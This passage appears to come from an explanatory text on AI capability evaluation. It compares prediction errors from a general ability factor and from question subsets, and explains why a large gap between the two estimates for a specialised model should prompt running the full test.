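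| Evidence | Typical error in percentage points |
|---|---|
| General factor alone | 7.3 |
| 50 questions alone | 6.9 |
| General factor and 50 questions | 5.0 |
| General factor and 200 questions | 3.1 |

This trade-off is worthwhile for an ordinary model, but averaging could hide the danger of a specialised one. If a specialised model gets 85% on the 50 questions and the factor predicts 60%, the weighted average is only about 73%. The 25-point gap is two and a half times the typical difference between the two estimates, so the developer should suspect that the general prediction doesn't apply to this model and run the full test.
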